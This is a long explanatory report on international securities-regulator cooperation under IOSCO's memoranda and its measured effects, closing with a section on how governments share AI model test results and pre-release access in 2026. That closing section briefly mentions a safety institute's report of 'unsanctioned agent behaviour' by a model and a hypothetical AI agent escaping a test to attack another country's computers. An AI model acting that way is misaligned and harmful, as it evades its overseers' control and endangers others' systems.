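The EMMoU, which China has not signed, would not necessarily have settled the dispute over Chinese audit papers. Its signatories represent that no secrecy law should prevent them from sharing such papers, so China could no longer have argued that the papers fell outside the promise. But it could still have refused on grounds of national interest. The EMMoU drops the word "essential", which the MMoU puts before "national interest", and this if anything makes refusal easier.

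Applicants go through the same screening steps as before, but the guidance is somewhat more demanding. IOSCO tells them to explain any court decision that affects their powers. If a regulator has to go through a court or prosecutor to obtain records, it must show that this route is quick, certain and confidential, and that nobody can block it with one appeal after another. As a new penalty, the three chairs can move a signatory that no longer meets the terms from Appendix A.1 to A.2. This threat is easier to carry out than expulsion because the other signatories would keep a partner for most purposes.

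### Thirty signatories in eight years

By the end of 2024, regulators from 32 jurisdictions had applied to sign the EMMoU. Kenya, Malaysia and Spain joined 27 other signatories in May 2025, making 30, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* (2025). The SFC's list, last updated on 11 December 2025, has 29 entries, 20 on Appendix A.1 and nine on A.2. One entry names two Korean bodies, so the total appears to have stayed at 30. Mondo Visione's report on IOSCO's May 2026 annual meeting mentions no new EMMoU signatory.

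Japan is missing from the list, as is every member of the European Union except Spain.

IOSCO acknowledges in its 2024 report that members were not applying as fast as it had expected. The screening group set up a working group to find out why and to suggest ways of encouraging them. IOSCO credits this effort with an increase in applications, but its report does not give the reasons the working group found.

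IOSCO's own rules may help explain why more regulators haven't joined the EMMoU. A regulator that stays out faces no deadline or penalty and keeps all its rights under the MMoU. The EMMoU also has no equivalent of the MMoU's Appendix B. Because a regulator can't warn its finance minister that it will lose its vote, it has to argue that better evidence from about thirty partners is worth a fight in parliament over access to telephone records.

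The MMoU had 64 signatories after less than eight years, roughly twice the EMMoU's total after a similar period. By then IOSCO had set a deadline for the MMoU but had not yet adopted any penalties. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the deadline, because the EMMoU requires more of its signatories. Rules on audit papers and telephone data are often outside securities law, in laws that other ministries oversee. A regulator that has already signed the MMoU also gains less from signing the EMMoU than it gained from the MMoU.

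### Oversight without a suspect

The MMoU does not cover supervision, the routine work of licensing firms, inspecting them and watching for signs that one is running short of money. This work usually starts without any suspicion of wrongdoing. For example, when a broker from one country applies for a licence in another, the regulator there would like to know whether the broker's home regulator has ever disciplined the firm's directors. It suspects no breach, so it has little use for a request form that requires the facts of one.

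IOSCO (2010) addressed this on 25 May 2010 with a set of principles on supervisory cooperation, published with a report and a sample memorandum. Langton (2010), in *IOSCO releases principles on cross-border supervision*, quotes a statement that the framework was for cooperation "outside of enforcement matters", including joint inspections. The framework was meant to help supervise firms that work across borders, such as hedge funds, credit rating agencies, and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers.

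A-Team Insight's *IOSCO Publishes Principles on Cross Border Supervisory Cooperation* quotes three reasons the report gave for regulators to hold back. Regulators feared handing their responsibilities to somebody else, losing control over the firms in their own market, and spending so much time on foreign requests that their own work would suffer. The first two fears hardly arise in an enforcement case, where one authority supplies a file and the authority that requested it decides what to do about the suspect. In supervision, however, both regulators may have a continuing say over the same firm.

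The principles therefore set no single standard. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Compendium of Standards*, a guide to international financial rules, they help IOSCO's members design arrangements suited to their own markets and legal powers. Two regulators might rely on occasional telephone calls or sign a memorandum. For the largest cross-border groups, the report recommended a "college", in which the regulators concerned jointly oversee the whole group. This flexibility makes the principles easy to accept, but it also leaves IOSCO without a list of requirements for screening anyone.

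Members of IOSCO's Asia-Pacific Regional Committee later wrote their own *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding for Supervisory Cooperation*, and Malaysia signed it in October 2022. Under this memorandum, a regulator that receives a licence application can ask the firm's home regulator about the firm's finances, its past sanctions, the integrity of its directors and whether its application is truthful. Regulators also intend to warn each other of emergencies. A regulator may also visit a firm in another regulator's territory, normally with at least thirty days' notice and on terms the two work out case by case.

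The promises are weaker than those in the MMoU. Help depends on each regulator's resources as well as its domestic law, and a regulator "may" volunteer information, whereas the MMoU calls for all reasonable efforts to do so. The general principles acknowledge that a regulator's ability to cooperate depends on its domestic powers, which is close to the formula that IOSCO's members used in Rio in 1986. They contain no representation about secrecy laws.

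A regulator may use the information it receives only for supervision. If a licence check turns up signs of fraud, the regulator has to send a new request under the MMoU or EMMoU before it can use the papers it already holds in an enforcement case. The second request gives the sender a chance to check that its law allows the new use, since a country may let its regulator share a file for licensing but forbid the file's use in a prosecution.

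Cryptocurrency firms have made the need for such exchanges more obvious. Most of the large ones operate worldwide, often in countries that have only just begun to license them. In October 2025 IOSCO published a review of how twenty jurisdictions were applying some of its recommendations for crypto markets. It reported that regulators' use of existing mechanisms for sharing information across borders "remains relatively limited", and recommended that IOSCO consider better ways of sharing information, including cooperation "beyond enforcement" (IOSCO, 2025). Matthew Long of the FCA, who co-chaired the review, said regulators should share information proactively when they license and supervise firms as well as when they investigate them.

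A lack of agreements does not seem to be the main cause. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO reviews implementation of recommendations for crypto and digital asset markets* (2025) notes that most members have mechanisms for cooperation, though some face hurdles in using them. IOSCO's explanation is that many jurisdictions are still developing their rules. A regulator that has not started to license crypto exchanges has no supervisory files on them to share, whatever agreements it has signed. The reviewers relied largely on regulators' answers to questions. They also chose jurisdictions partly because these already had a regulatory framework, so the situation elsewhere may well be worse.

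The finding is weak evidence of how well regulators cooperate over ordinary brokers and funds. Still, fifteen years after the principles, IOSCO has no worldwide equivalent of the MMoU for supervision, and its 2026 work program does not propose one. The program does include further crypto reviews using a formal assessment method.

### Sending names out of Europe

Almost every request under the MMoU involves information about a named person. If Pellam had been a broker in Madrid, the Spanish regulator would have had to send the SEC the identity of a client, his payments and a recording of his interview. All of this is personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018.

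The regulation restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A transfer is simplest if the European Commission has found that the receiving country protects data adequately. Otherwise, a public authority can rely on a legally binding instrument with the foreign authority, or on an administrative arrangement, approved by a data-protection authority, that gives the people concerned enforceable rights. The regulation also allows exceptions, for instance for important reasons of public interest, but European data-protection authorities read them narrowly and do not want them to become the normal basis for regular exchanges.

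The MMoU did not meet these conditions because it is not binding and gives private persons no rights. A European regulator that honoured its promise to the SEC therefore risked breaking European law. It could have refused without breaching the MMoU, but then other regulators could have relied much less on its representation about blocking laws. A national regulator could not solve this by asking its parliament to amend the law, because the rule came from the EU.

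In 2019, regulators inside and outside the EEA agreed on an Administrative Arrangement for these transfers. It supplements the MMoU with data-protection safeguards, and regulators on both sides have to sign it. An assessment group reviews how they apply the safeguards through a survey every two years, and sent out the second in 2024. Between surveys, signatories are also supposed to review their own practice and report problems.

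Unlike the MMoU's screening, the survey asks about practice, and it keeps asking. Its weakness is that regulators report on themselves.

At the end of 2024, the arrangement had 63 signatories, 30 from the EEA and 33 from elsewhere. The MMoU had 130, so at least 67 of its signatories had not signed the arrangement. Those regulators can still ask a European regulator for a client's name, but the European regulator needs another legal basis for sending it. IOSCO runs workshops to persuade more members to sign and presents the arrangement as a way to guarantee that they can keep exchanging personal data.

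### Why not amend the MMoU?

IOSCO could have added audit papers, telephone records and data protection to the MMoU itself, but only if the signatories unanimously recommended the amendment. Unanimity is possible, since the signatories revised the text in May 2012, when there were 82 of them. But a tougher list of powers is harder to agree on, because every regulator whose law falls short would have to vote for a standard that it could not meet, and might later lose its place as a result.

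A fixed list helps applicants because the standard stays the same while a parliament fixes the fault that screening found in its law. If IOSCO could raise the requirements by a simple majority, a country might change its law only to find that the requirements had gone up in the meantime. Regulators that had already signed would need screening again, and some would fail.

IOSCO put the new powers in a separate text, so the older signatories did not have to choose. As a result, coverage is uneven. The EMMoU's 30 signatories are about 23% of the MMoU's 131, but a request under the EMMoU requires both regulators to have signed it. Thirty regulators make 435 pairs and 131 make 8,515, by the formula used earlier for bilateral agreements, so the EMMoU covers only about 5% of the possible pairs. It is more useful in practice than that figure suggests, because the 30 include regulators in the United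 States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Hong Kong and Singapore, where investigators are likely to look for evidence more often than in most places.

The EMMoU, like the MMoU, requires its signatories to agree unanimously on any amendment, so each new signatory adds a possible veto. If IOSCO moves every MMoU signatory to the EMMoU, as it aims to, the EMMoU's list of powers will be as hard to extend as the MMoU's, and investigators who need a further power may have to wait for a third memorandum.

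## Has the memorandum worked?

According to IOSCO, signatories exchanged information 526 times in 2006 and 6,359 times in 2024, and about 63,000 times in total since the memorandum began. The recent figures include exchanges under the EMMoU. New signatories explain much of the early growth but little of the later growth. Few regulators joined between 2021 and 2024, but the annual total still rose by 15%.

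The MMoU started slowly. IOSCO counted 56 exchanges of information in 2003, compared with 5,532 in 2021. It called this an almost hundredfold increase in eight years, though the two counts are eighteen years apart.

### What the totals leave out

IOSCO's count of "exchanges" may include requests that produced no information. Its 2022 anniversary release describes the 2021 figure both as exchanges of information and as requests. If IOSCO counts requests, a refused request adds as much to the total as one that produced a full set of bank records, and the total also includes the SEC's unsuccessful requests for Chinese audit papers.

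IOSCO's annual report for 2024 does not report how many requests signatories refused, how long they took to answer, or whether the evidence was useful. It does mention new guidance for signatories on sharing information promptly and volunteering it, which suggests that some could do better at both.

France made 374 of the 3,330 requests in 2016, the United States 360 and the United Kingdom 329, together almost a third of the total. These figures come from two studies that Roger Silvers, an accounting scholar at the University of Utah who has also worked at the SEC, enclosed with *Outsourcing and third-party relationships* (2021), a letter to the Financial Stability Board.

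The totals also include requests that regulators would have made anyway. In fiscal year 2003 the SEC sent foreign regulators 309 requests by all routes, more than five times the number of exchanges all signatories made under the MMoU that year. Thirteen years later it sent 360 requests under the MMoU. Much of the SEC's use of the MMoU has therefore probably replaced requests under its bilateral agreements. The MMoU has probably added more for regulators that had few or no such agreements.

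A regulator also has to notice a suspicious foreign trade before it can ask about it. In early 2025 IOSCO published a review of market surveillance in 34 jurisdictions, which found that many regulators could not map their ability to watch trading across borders. Later that year it launched a review of its enforcement principles 10 to 12, with 49 participants. These principles cover a regulator's powers to inspect, investigate and punish, and whether it uses them credibly. Cooperation with foreign regulators comes under separate principles, so even a favourable result would not show how well the participants answer each other's requests.

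### Learning from the dates

Because the requests are confidential, researchers have looked for the MMoU's effects in court cases, share prices and investment. They can't simply compare the years before and after 2002, because in the same period the SEC got a larger budget and a major new law on company accounts, and investors almost everywhere bought more foreign shares.

Regulators signed the MMoU in different years, which helps in judging whether it has worked. Two regulators can use it with each other only after both have signed. Germany signed in 2003, Singapore in 2005 and Denmark in 2006, so Singapore could use it with Germany from 2005 and with Denmark from 2006.

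Suppose that in 2005 Singaporean investors' holdings of German shares grew by 21% and their holdings of Danish shares by 10% (both figures are invented). Anything that made Singaporeans keener on foreign shares in general should have affected both. The German holdings grew by an extra 10% (1.21 / 1.10 = 1.10), which might be because of the new link or because German shares were a better buy that year. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher looks at investors in countries that had no new link with Germany. If their German holdings also outgrew their Danish ones by 10%, the link explains none of the extra growth in Singaporean holdings.

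An equation can make thousands of these comparisons at once. Leaving out some controls, Silvers (2021), in *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*, used this one:

ln E(*H*ᵢⱼₜ) = *a*ᵢⱼ + *b*ᵢₜ + *c*ⱼₜ + λ*L*ᵢⱼₜ

*H* is the value of the shares in country *j* that investors in country *i* hold at the end of year *t*, and E(*H*) is its expected value. The term *a* covers anything about the pair that stays the same over time, such as distance or a common language. The term *b* covers anything that affected all of country *i*'s foreign investment that year, and *c* covers anything that affected all foreign investment in country *j* that year. *L* is 1 once both regulators have signed and 0 before. The estimated proportional effect of a link on holdings is *e*^λ − 1.

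The method works only if countries did not time their signatures to coincide with changes in investment. *The Influence of Cross-Border Cooperation on Equity Market Liquidity* (2018) presents the MMoU as a shock arguably independent of firms, investors and, to some extent, regulators. Silvers points out that the attacks of 11 September prompted the political push, and that when a country joined often depended on obscure secrecy laws or the workload of IOSCO's reviewers.

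This argument is more convincing for the creation of the MMoU than for each country's decision to join. A government that wants foreign capital may open its market and sign in the same year. The equation accounts for a market opening that attracts investors from all countries equally, but not for one that mainly attracts investors from countries that have already signed.

### More cases against foreign companies

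The other study that Silvers enclosed, *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* (2020), first examines whether the SEC took more action against foreign companies listed in the United States once their home regulators had joined the memorandum. It covers 1,652 companies from 59 countries between 1995 and 2010. Each company counts once for every year it appears in the data, which gives 14,592 "firm-years".

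| Position of the home regulator | Firm-years | With SEC enforcement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not applied to join | 8,292 | 52 | 0.63% |
| Had applied or joined | 6,300 | 121 | 1.92% |

Enforcement was about three times as common in the second group. After Silvers controlled for the company's size, its share price movements and recent private lawsuits against it (a rough guide to misconduct), the odds of SEC action were still 2.8 times as high. They were 2.2 times as high when he also controlled for fixed differences between countries and for the year, which should remove most of the effect of the SEC's growing budget. The result barely changed when he left out Britain and Canada, which supplied many of the companies, and it was similar for countries that joined early and late.

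This is good evidence that something changed around the time a regulator joined, but weaker evidence that requests under the MMoU caused the change. Silvers counted from the date of application, and the median applicant waited about 14 months to sign, so some cases in the second group date from before the SEC could use the memorandum with the regulator involved. The study also doesn't trace cases back to requests, so it can't show which of the 121 relied on foreign evidence.

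### What investors did

A dealer in shares offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The gap, called the bid-ask spread, partly protects the dealer against customers who know something he doesn't. If the MMoU makes it easier to catch insiders who trade from abroad, dealers should need less protection and the spread should narrow.

In the second half of the 2020 study, Silvers tested this on about 1.1 million quarterly observations of shares worldwide, from 2000 to mid-2014. He compared shares listed outside their company's home country, which a regulator finds hardest to police alone, with purely domestic shares in the same market. Once the two regulators were linked, spreads on the foreign-listed shares narrowed by 25% to 35%, depending on the method. Spreads on the same companies' shares at home narrowed by only about 6%, a result of borderline statistical significance.

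The MMoU may also have affected how companies report to investors. In *The effects of cross-border cooperation on disclosure enforcement, earnings attributes, and transparency* (2021), Silvers found that foreign companies listed in the United States improved on several measures of accounting quality after their home regulators joined.

Large investors seem to have responded to the memorandum. Lang, Maffett and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment*, studied where mutual funds around the world put their money. After a country's regulator was linked to the SEC, funds from third countries moved money into that country's companies with an American listing and out of those without one. The relative gain was $110 billion. These funds benefited from American oversight without their own regulators having to do anything.

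The mutual-fund study by Lang and colleagues found no net change in total foreign investment in a country. Silvers's 2021 study of country pairs found that a link raised cross-border shareholdings by 11%. Silvers, who also co-wrote the mutual-fund study, attributes the difference to the mutual-fund study's design, which could not allow for changes in how attractive each country was to investors. The equation in his 2021 study allows for these changes with the term *c*.

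The 11% comes from an International Monetary Fund survey of holdings from 2001 to 2017. The estimate of λ was 0.105, and *e*^0.105 − 1 is about 0.11. Silvers tried to make the result disappear in several ways:

- He left out pairs that were never linked, and then everything except 22 developed markets, and the effect remained.
- He added trade in goods between the two countries, which hardly changed it.
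- He shuffled the real signing dates among countries at random 1,000 times. Only 32 of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the real dates did.

A more traditional statistical method gave 20%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Silvers also applies the 11% to average total holdings of $16.8 trillion to get a gain of roughly $1.8 trillion. That estimate is probably too high, because many pairs of countries were not linked for some or all of those years, so a link could not have raised their holdings. Investors may also have moved money from unlinked countries to linked ones, in which case part of the gain in linked countries was a loss to unlinked ones.

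About 78% of the effect appeared in the year of the link. Few investigations finish that quickly, so investors were presumably responding to the prospect of better enforcement, or took the signature as a sign that a country was safe. A signature can also open a market to investors, as it could under India's rules, and so bring in money even if the two regulators never exchange a document.

Silvers wrote or co-wrote all four studies, so a test by researchers with no connection to him would be valuable. None of the estimates covers all the costs and benefits. Silvers notes that the 2020 study leaves out costs such as the loss of financial privacy.

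### The memorandum or the new law?

Many countries changed their laws in order to sign. Suppose Velmara, the invented country with strict bank secrecy, amends its banking act in 2012 and signs in 2013. If the SEC then brings more cases against Velmaran companies, the main reason may be the new act, which would also let Velmara's commission hand over bank records requested under a bilateral memorandum. In the 2020 study, spreads on foreign-listed shares began to narrow about nine months before the link, which fits an effect of new laws. But dealers might also have acted early because they knew a signature was coming.

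Silvers regards such reforms as part of the MMoU's effect, since regulators sought them in order to join. This is reasonable for judging what IOSCO's whole project achieved, but it does not show whether a memorandum adds anything where regulators already have the powers, or whether it would achieve anything where a parliament refuses to grant them.

Comparing country pairs removes part of the problem. If Velmara's new act makes investors everywhere more confident, the equation attributes the increase to Velmara and not to the link. But the act matters most to countries whose regulators are likely to ask for Velmaran bank records, and most of those countries had signed the memorandum by 2013. They become linked to Velmara on the day it signs, while the comparison group is the countries that have not signed, which have less to gain from the act. So the estimated effect of the link can still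 include some of the effect of the act.

The mutual-fund study has a similar strength and weakness. It compares companies from the same country, so a reform that reassured investors about all of them would not affect the comparison, but one that mainly helped the SEC would, because it would favour the companies with an American listing.

The best clue comes from blocking laws, which forbid giving information to foreign authorities. Silvers compared foreign-listed shares of companies whose home country had such a law with those of companies whose home country did not. In these comparisons, the country of listing had no blocking law.

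| Blocking laws studied | Fall in spreads, home country without one | Fall in spreads, home country with one |
|---|---|---|
| In the EU | about 35% | about 56% |
| Outside the EU | about 35% | about 41% |

The gap for EU countries is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the gap for the others could be. On the whole, the shares gained most where the legal obstacles had been greatest, as one would expect if removing those obstacles caused much of the gain. This supports IOSCO's decision to check a regulator's law before letting it sign. It is not evidence that a signature alone would have had the same effect.

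A better test would compare the regulators that changed their law to sign with those that already had the required powers. If enforcement rose as much in the second group, the memorandum itself, rather than the legal changes, would explain most of the increase.

### Do regulators want the same things?

Legal scholars disagree about how much agreements of this kind can achieve. One side, whose best-known advocate is Anne-Marie Slaughter, expects networks of regulators to cooperate well because their members have similar jobs and interests, and a regulator that helps with a foreign case will later need help with its own. Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued in a 2009 article that such networks weaken where national interests diverge, because regulators answer to their own governments and publics.

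The rise in enforcement fits the first view and would be hard to explain if non-binding promises were worthless, as some sceptics have feared. Silvers also reports that regulators often mention reciprocity in their requests and remind each other of past favours. In his data, spreads narrowed more where investors in the country of listing held more of the home country's shares. The listing country's regulator presumably expected to deal with the home regulator often, and had more reason to learn how the home country's law worked.

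Other findings fit Verdier's argument better. Silvers found no significant improvement in spreads where the country of listing was outside the EU and had its own blocking law. A government that protects its own information may have little interest in pursuing cases in other countries. He also found no effect on investment in countries with capital controls, but this is weaker evidence about regulators, since investors may not have been allowed to buy.

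In his letter to the Financial Stability Board, Silvers warns of another conflict of interest, which arises when countries supervise firms that provide services to banks. As more countries cooperate, a country that stays out becomes more attractive to firms that want to avoid oversight. The same is true of the MMoU. A haven that profits from secrecy does not share the other regulators' interest in ending it, which helps explain why IOSCO eventually turned to penalties.

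The averages cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect routine cases to go well. When the FCA identifies a junior banker's brother for the SEC, nobody in the British government has a reason to object. The two sides disagree about cases where the target matters to its own government. To test their views, a researcher would need to know how often signatories refuse requests about state-owned companies, large employers or a minister's friends, but those refusals are confidential.

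The dispute over Chinese audit papers is the best-documented case of this kind. A securities lawyer writing in the World Federation of Exchanges' *Political interference threatens advances in cross-border market regulation* worried that wider quarrels between the two countries would distract regulators from protecting investors. He thought politics had disrupted a relationship between regulators that might otherwise have worked. Verdier could accept that description but conclude that if a government can override its regulator whenever an important interest is involved, the regulators' shared outlook will not protect a request when the stakes are high.

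Switzerland is harder to explain with Verdier's argument. Bank secrecy was a national interest there, yet the country amended its law after failing IOSCO's screening. Switzerland also had an interest in belonging to the network, and that interest was strong enough to help change the law, although the network was not the only source of pressure.

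## What do governments now share about unreleased AI models?

Under published statements of intent, AI institutes exchange four things: methods for testing models, results on released models, results on unreleased models, and access to unreleased models. They share methods freely. Developers usually give access directly, and in 2026 the American government intervened twice over which foreigners could have it. The institutes have not agreed on a list of records to share or on a check of each applicant's law. Securities regulators had agreed on both before anyone tried to measure whether sharing worked.

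### Test methods

The United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model". They would share information about all their activities "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

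The MMoU has no similar mention of contracts. The FCA gets a broker's records by ordering the broker to produce them, so the broker cannot set conditions. An AI institute often gets a model because the developer agreed to provide it, and the agreement may limit who else can see the results. Such an agreement could prevent two governments from sharing results even if both have excellent secrecy laws.

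Britain made a similar arrangement with Canada in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), their AI institutes will share information on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced models and explore coordinated tests. The full text, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, adds that sensitive reports may go through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies have shared secrets for decades. Britain and Canada can therefore use an existing secure channel that most other governments with an AI institute cannot access. The text does not specify whether the reports would include test results on unreleased models.

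A wider group of AI institutes and similar offices has worked together since 2024. Its ten members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it changed its mandate and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom coordinates it.

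The network has reported three joint exercises.

| Date | What members tested | Models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Two models that anyone could download |
| July 2025 | Agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools), for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | A mix of downloadable models and ones that run only on their developers' servers |

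None of the published accounts mentions an unreleased model. Members exchanged prompts, translations, tasks, scoring methods and scores. UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) explains that in the third exercise, members mainly wanted to align how they test agents. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

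The American institute helped to lead the first exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) does not list it among the participants in the second, and it is also absent from UK AISI's list for the third. Other governments can develop testing methods without it, because anyone can practise on a public model, but most of the unreleased models they worry about are American.

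Members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance, written for outside evaluators, covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping logs and getting a model to perform as well as it can. A government with no access to unreleased models can apply all of it to the models it can access.

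### Test results

Once a model is on the market, an institute can publish what it found. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions one such report, the British institute's account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Other governments get the same report as the public, and the institute decides what to leave out.

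Results on unreleased models are much harder to find. In the best-documented exchange between governments, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024, using access the developers gave them before release. The tests went beyond the memorandum signed that April, which provided for a joint test only on a public model. The institutes published their reports in November and December, within a month of each release, so the other members of the network could read them only when the models were already in use.

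In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Every government could therefore read the British results, though almost none had access to the model.

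Readers interpreted those findings differently. The think tank CEPA described them as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports a significant leap over earlier models, but also notes the institute's caveat that it could not say for certain whether Mythos could successfully attack well-defended systems. A government that runs a power grid would want to know which defences the institute had tested, which a public summary may not include.

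### Who received the models of 2026

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Under Project Glasswing, it picked twelve American technology companies and about forty other organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. The project mostly left out European authorities. The Decoder reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and that only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic. The German agency gained some insight into how the model works but could not test it.

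The European Union lobbied for access, and in late May Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then had to agree on terms. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, one open question was how much access Anthropic might get to European systems while ENISA used the model. A rule that covered only the developer's trade secrets would not protect the agency's secrets.

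On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* reports that each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A private company was therefore screening recipients on how securely they would hold the material, which IOSCO apparently never checks.

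Ten days later, on 12 June, the American government overrode Anthropic's choices. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", as quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Fable is the more restricted version that Anthropic offers to the public. The order was an export control, and it also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

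After the order, some early testers, including the security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026), but ENISA was cut off. In late June the US government let more than 100 US companies and institutions have Mythos 5, The Business Times reported in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The British institute had already tested the models by then. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

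Known access by government testers, as reported by mid-October 2026, looks like this.

| Model | Bodies that received it | Bodies that did not, or had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The US government; the UK AI Security Institute, before the announcement | Germany's cybersecurity agency, which had only talks |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The UK AI Security Institute, before release; ENISA, in September | ENISA waited over three months after Anthropic's first offer of Mythos |
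| Claude Mythos 5.1 | US organisations only | The UK AI Security Institute and ENISA, at least in September |
| GPT-6 Astra | The UK AI Security Institute, before public release; ENISA, by 10 September | None reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The UK AI Security Institute, by 12 October | None reported |

OpenAI shared more with the EU than Anthropic did that September, either because it was more willing or because it faced fewer restrictions. The European Commission said that ENISA had already received OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra (Sfrijan, *UE obține acces la Mythos 5*, 2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA first tested Mythos after months of argument over the type and scope of its access, and that the American restrictions complicated the talks.

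### The White House and the British testers

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and kept it from the British institute, which had tested all of Anthropic's earlier models of this kind before release. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the British until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". He wanted the government to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

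The request probably explains the decision on Mythos 5.1, though this is unproven. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked for this. Anthropic declined to comment, but had said earlier that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access in the United States and abroad.

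The official's account is consistent with the British tests of Astra, because the American government could have tested that model first. But the account leaves open how long an American review might take. A British institute can still test a model before its public release if that review takes three days, but not if it lasts until after the launch.

Britain lobbied against the request, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped it. The president's spokespeople did not immediately comment to Reuters, whose summary of the story ran in The Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.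 He said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

In June the American government used a legal order, and in September a request seems to have been enough. Britain's access rests on voluntary agreements with the developers, so it could not claim a right to access in either case. The American government also did not have to give Britain a reason, whereas a signatory of the MMoU must give one if it refuses a request. British ministers could only ask the companies and the American government to reconsider.

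### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

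A channel like this is useful once something has gone wrong, for example if an AI agent escapes from a test in one country and attacks computers in the other. But a government can only use it if it knows about the incident. The Business Times reports that Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, which would give Washington more to pass on. Telling another government about an incident requires much less trust than sharing a test result, since the affected country may discover the attack anyway.

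### How much should they share?

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) gives the most detailed published answer, and it is cautious. It recommends that the institutes share potentially useful information with the whole network if the information is neither sensitive nor proprietary and leaking it could not help somebody build more capable AI or threaten national security. They should keep information that doesn't meet these conditions from the network for now, though they might still share it bilaterally with a trusted ally. They should decide uncertain cases one by one.

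Applied to the four kinds of information, her test gives these results:

- **Test methods.** Share general standards and testing software by default. Decide case by case on detailed methods, because the tricks that bring out a dangerous ability in a test could also help a criminal.
- **Results shared after release.** Decide case by case, even if the institute did the testing before release. The level of detail matters, and a developer may object to some of it.
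- **Results shared before release.** Keep these from the network by default.
- **Access before release.** Keep this from the network too, along with secrets such as a model's weights, the numbers that make it work and that a thief could copy.

Thurnherr has two main reasons. If an institute shares a developer's secrets too widely, a developer that does not have to cooperate can stop providing models, which leaves the institute with nothing to share. Each new recipient also makes a leak more likely, and even a leaked result without trade secrets could show a rival which line of research is worth pursuing.

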